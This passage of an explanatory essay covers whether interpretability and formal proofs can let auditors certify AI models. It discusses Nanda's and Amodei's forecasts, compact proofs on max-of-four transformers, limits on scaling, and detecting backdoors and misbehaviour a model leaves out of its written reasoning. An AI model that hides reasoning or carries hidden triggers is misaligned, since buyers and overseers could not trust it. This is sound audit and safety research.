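The hardest part is proving that a problem is absent, because an inspector who has explained 99% of a model can't tell whether deception is in the other 1%. Nanda still thought interpretability was useful as one safeguard among several, and he was more hopeful about using it to show that a problem exists. He also acknowledged that AI systems doing the research might change this assessment. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". In December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards directly solving practical problems.

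Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more optimistic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

The 2027 goal is less than a month away if it means the start of 2027, or about a year away if it means the end. Published results are well short of it. Even the 58% that Sheshadri and colleagues measured came from a tool that doesn't look inside the model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's team had shifted away from its long-term programme of "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". The team now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting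 misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning and finding the causes of real incidents.

Both teams now put less effort into the complete explanation that an auditor would need to rule out every harmful behaviour. This change is not an admission that the forecast failed. Lindsey attributes it partly to growing demand, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and the longer bet still has years to run.

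Amodei and Nanda also have different standards in mind. Suppose 5% of delivered models have a hidden fault, and a scan finds 90% of such faults without false alarms. After a clean scan, the chance of a fault falls from 5% to about 0.5%. Such a scan would be a great help to a buyer and would satisfy Amodei's "most", but an auditor still couldn't use it to certify that the model has no fault.

Weight inspection may also cover only a small part of a model. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized commercial model, but that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the researchers had found at most about 3%. Amodei opposed making such scans compulsory at that stage because it was unclear what companies should be required to do, and a buyer writing a contract has the same difficulty deciding what to require.

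### Shorter proofs from better explanations

A mathematical proof could avoid error rates and differing interpretations. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on a very simple task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time.

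There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove a model's accuracy by trying them all. The researchers looked for proofs that needed less computation by working out how the models work. Each model attends more to larger numbers, then copies the number it attends to most. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so in the list 12, 40, 41, 7, the number 41 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 40.

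With a partial explanation, a proof needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers. A fuller explanation lets the proof treat many of those lists together:

| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation; tries every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The model's division into separate parts | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| The full explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

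With the full explanation, the proof takes about 67 million times less computation than trying every input. The guarantee is weaker because the explanation isn't exact, and the proof has to assume that every unexplained part does as much harm as possible. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues found tighter guarantees for models that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to grade how accurate and simple an explanation is. Two audit teams could use them to settle which of two explanations is better.

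These proofs also suit a configuration audit because they apply to exact weights. The general argument is the same for every model of this design, but a computer has to run the final calculation on each set of weights. A contractor could record the result beside the model's digest in the manifest, and an auditor could repeat the calculation. If the model were quantized, the contractor would have to run the calculation again on the quantized weights.

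### Attempts to scale the proofs

Small unexplained errors can add up from layer to layer. If each layer can multiply earlier errors by up to *K* and add a new one, the worst case is:

*error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error*

With *K* = 2 and a new error of 0.01 per layer, the limit is 0.15 after four layers and about 41 after twelve. The real errors may mostly cancel, but the proof can't rely on that without an explanation of why they do. Gross and colleagues had this problem even in a one-layer model, when they simplified several blocks of weights separately. They suspect that larger networks often have no short explanation of why the errors stay small.

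Their proofs also required people to write a new argument for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to produce the argument automatically from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers at once. In tests on a 33-million-weight model that writes children's stories, the method gave a meaningful guarantee for some individual layers, but the possible error for the whole model was so large that the guarantee was worthless.

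Work on narrower guarantees has also been limited to small scales. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies what parts of a model do across a range of similar inputs, but it uses the certificates to decide which parts to remove only in an example with 1,218 weights. A model with seven billion weights is nearly six million times as large. Ladner and Althoff can certify how closely a stand-in matches one layer of GPT-2 for all the rewordings in a set. Retraining the stand-in reduced the certified error by about 90%, but of the 20 strongest features, they could guarantee only two or three would survive a rewording. They can't yet extend the guarantee through the entire model.

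AI systems can now write very long proofs that a computer checks line by line. This could spare people from writing each argument by hand, and the auditor would have to trust only the checking program, not the AI. But the story-writing model already had an automatic method, and its guarantee failed because of unexplained errors. An AI system would have to discover why those errors cancel, and there may be no short explanation.

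A proof also needs an exact statement to prove, such as "the output is the largest of the four numbers". Nobody has a formula for "this photograph contains a truck", let alone for "harmful". The 2022 theorem applies to AI inspectors too. A system that could quickly prove that clean models contain no backdoor could also quickly tell them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out for the models it covers.

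### Which claims an auditor could certify

An auditor could already use weight inspection to help show that a known fault is present. Inspection helps the auditor decide where to look, and a test on the exact files confirms the fault. Because the certificate then relies on the test, the inspection method's unknown error rates matter little. If the inspection finds nothing, the auditor should record only which method the team used and what the team looked for.

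For an update, the auditor can certify part of the claim. The contract could allow changes to only one block of weights, and the auditor could verify compliance by comparing the digests of all the other tensors before and after the update. This restriction doesn't limit how the model's behaviour can change. The comparison methods that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested can suggest what an update taught the model, but a careful attacker can evade them.

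To go further, the contractor would have to define "only what was intended" numerically, for example that no score changes by more than 0.05 on photographs without snow. Tests on a sample could then support the claim within a stated margin. It might be possible to prove the claim for every such photograph by adapting Ladner and Althoff's method to compare the old layers with the new ones instead of with a stand-in, but this would face the same problems of scale.

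An auditor can certify the absence of harmful behaviour only in very small models. Suppose the model that controls the water pump sees only the current readings of its two pressure sensors. A computer that tries a million combinations a second would test all 4.3 billion in about 72 minutes. If the valve shuts whenever it should, the model has no hidden trigger, whatever its weights look like. The detector has far too many possible inputs to test this way. A colour photograph of 640 by 640 pixels has 1,228,800 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible photographs has nearly three million digits.

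### What an inspectable model would cost a buyer

Some researchers design models to be easier to inspect. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes transformers that can be checked by a solver, a program that either proves a statement for every input in a stated range or returns a counterexample. A solver could show, for instance, that one circuit always makes the same decision as a short reference program. The paper's goal is to verify narrow claims like this one, not whole language models.

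Another approach restricts the network during training so that engineers can convert it into an ordinary program afterwards. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) mentions both this work and the recovery of readable programs from small transformers trained on simple algorithmic tasks. A reviewer could read such a program in much the way intended in the 1992 audit procedure.

The buyer would mainly give up ability and speed. Gao and colleagues estimated that their weight-sparse models need at least 100 times as much computing power as ordinary models. Even at 100 times, the detector could process only about one picture every three seconds on the same aircraft computer. The buyer would also have fewer suppliers to choose from and could not expect the newest models within 30 days of release.

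A simpler solution for the pump is an ordinary program that shuts the valve whenever either sensor reads more than 8 bar, whatever the model recommends. The auditor can read that rule, so the contractor can use a model of any complexity. But no rule this simple can correct a detector that mistakes a truck for a bus.

The detector's buyer could instead pay for material that makes inspection more informative: the previous version's weights, a random seed chosen by the buyer, and a set of clean and deliberately faulty copies for measuring a method's error rates. Limits of 5% on misses and false alarms would require 118 copies. If one workstation can train a detector overnight, ten could train them all in 12 nights. For a large language model, it would be too expensive for the supplier to do more than train finished copies a little further, so the measured error rates would be of little use for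 judging how well the method detects faults from earlier in training.
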